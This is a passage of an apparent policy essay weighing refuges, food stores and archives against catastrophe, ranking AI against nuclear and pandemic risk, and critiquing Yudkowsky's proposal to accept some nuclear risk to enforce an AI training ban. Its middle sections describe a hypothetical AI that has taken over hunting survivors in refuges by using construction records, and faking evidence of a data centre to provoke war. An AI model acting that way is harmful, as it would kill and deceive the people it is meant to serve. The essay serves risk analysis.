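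Shulman and Thornley think that even a relatively small group of survivors could allow humanity to recover. That fits the lower estimates of a minimum viable population, but it is much less certain that so few people could rebuild an industrial society. Hanson has suggested filling refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would already have the skills that survivors need first. This would help more with surviving the early years than with regaining technology later.

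Food reserves are useful in more situations because they can save people who are alive when a catastrophe begins. A full-scale nuclear war might kill billions through famine, so stored food could pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even without counting benefits to the distant future. Special reserves would matter less after a disease that killed quickly, because survivors would inherit plenty of food.

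Stored knowledge has almost no effect on how many people die. Printed instructions for making soap, setting bones or smelting iron would help only if readers survived and had enough time and labour to use them. But copies are cheap and can sit in thousands of places, whereas a refuge protects one group. Digital archives are less useful, because survivors would need electricity and working computers to read them.

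All three precautions work best when the danger passes, so they may fail against an AI that is still running. Builders and suppliers keep records of a large refuge, and an AI that had taken over could probably read them. It could cut off the air supply, wait for the occupants to come out, or let its industries heat the planet until no shelter could keep them alive.

A refuge equipped to restore civilization might also attract an AI's attention, because an AI concerned about rivals could see its laboratories and engineers as a threat. Leaving out advanced technology would make the refuge less threatening, but its occupants would take longer to rebuild.

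How much an archive would help survivors depends heavily on the AI. Suppose it raises their chance of rebuilding from 80 to 90 per cent. If nobody is hunting or ruling them, and they have a 90 per cent chance of lasting long enough to rebuild, the archive adds nine percentage points to their chance of recovery. If an AI has a 75 per cent chance of leaving a remnant alive, and the remnant has only a 5 per cent chance of becoming free, the same archive adds less than 0.4 points, one twenty-fourth as much.

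Refuges would be more useful against an AI that attacked while it still depended on human workers, because it would probably fail soon afterwards.

### Ranking AI against nuclear war and pandemics

Recovery chances can also change which dangers a government puts first. Shulman and Thornley's figures for this century, all from Ord, give very different rankings depending on whether one counts deaths or lost futures:

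| Danger | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | More than 3% | 3% |
| AI | 10% (assumed) | 10% |

If each global catastrophe killed the same share of people, Ord's estimates would make AI twice as important as nuclear war to a government that considered only people alive today, and 100 times as important to one that considered only existential catastrophes. The ratios differ because Ord expects people to recover from nearly all nuclear wars. His estimates imply that only about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would permanently destroy humanity's potential.

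That recovery rate may be too optimistic. If one nuclear war in five led to permanent collapse, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 1 per cent, and AI would be only ten times as important. Shulman and Thornley also point out that even if humanity recovered from a nuclear war, the war could leave it more vulnerable to the next danger, or change which societies shape the future.

The best use of money depends on how cheaply each danger can be reduced, as well as on how serious it is. Suppose a given sum would remove a tenth of the nuclear risk but only a thousandth of the AI risk. Someone counting only existential catastrophes would then consider the two uses of the money equally good, while someone counting deaths would strongly prefer spending it on preventing nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley think a policy focused on the long term would move some money from preventing nuclear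 war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. They expect the difference to be small, because a government following the ordinary test would already have funded the best AI and pandemic measures.

### Accepting a risk of nuclear war to stop AI

Yudkowsky proposed a starker trade-off in a March 2023 essay for TIME. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on the large training runs that produce the most powerful AI models. Governments would shut down large clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, governments in the agreement should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. They should also put preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and accept some risk of such an exchange to enforce the ban.

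VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. He denied this in an addendum, writing that he still supported the taboo against first use. He proposed attacking a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

The trade can be written as an inequality. Suppose that a policy cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by a percentage points but raises the chance of nuclear war by n points. If L is the loss from each, the policy does more good than harm when:

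a × L(AI) > n × L(nuclear war)

The table gives the largest increase in nuclear risk worth accepting for each percentage point removed from AI risk, assuming that a nuclear war kills 60 per cent of people, roughly five billion. Where the future counts, it is again assumed to be worth 1,000 times as much as the lives of everyone now alive.

| AI catastrophe prevented | Counting only the living | Counting the future, 98% recovery after nuclear war | Counting the future, 90% recovery after nuclear war |
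|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1.7 points | 49 points | 10 points |
| 99 per cent die, 3% chance of recovery | 1.7 points | 47 points | 10 points |
| Half die, and the rest lose the future | 0.8 points | 49 points | 10 points |

If the survivors have so little chance of recovery, these limits are almost the same whether the AI kills 99 or 100 per cent of people. They depend far more on the chance of recovering from nuclear war. If an AI takeover would kill only half of humanity, a government that counted only people alive now should refuse to accept one more percentage point of nuclear risk to reduce AI risk by one point.

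The formula can also lead to extreme conclusions. In the middle column, a policy that cut AI risk by two percentage points would be acceptable even if it raised nuclear risk by more than 90 points, making nuclear war almost certain. Many people would take that as proof that something is wrong with the calculation. A contractualist would object on behalf of the five billion people the policy would sacrifice. Even someone who accepted the ethics should hesitate to start a nuclear war based on a guess that humanity would have a 98 per cent chance of recovery.

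The policy might also fail to reduce AI risk. A nuclear power might refuse the ultimatum, move its computers underground and speed up its research in the hope of defending itself. Its opponents would then have to start a war or back down, which would make later threats less believable. An AI that wanted people to fight could fake evidence of a hidden data centre. In any of these cases n could be large and a close to zero.

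VICE objected that nuclear weapons already exist, whereas the danger from AI was hypothetical, and doubted that any superpower could persuade another to stop. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the first objection is weaker now, but the second is still serious. Yudkowsky replies that countries should announce in advance what they would attack, because uncertainty about this has helped to start wars. He cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent for acting against a country that has not agreed to a ban. But Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and his proposal is so dangerous because it could mean attacking a country that can.

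Attacking a country that never agreed to the ban would also be hard to justify if it was building an AI only to develop medicines. Governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war could first cut off a country's supply of chips, impose sanctions, or spend far more on making AI safe. Airstrikes would be worth considering only for whatever risk remained after those measures, so *a* would be smaller than if the alternative were doing nothing. Yudkowsky called his plan a last resort and did not expect governments to adopt it.
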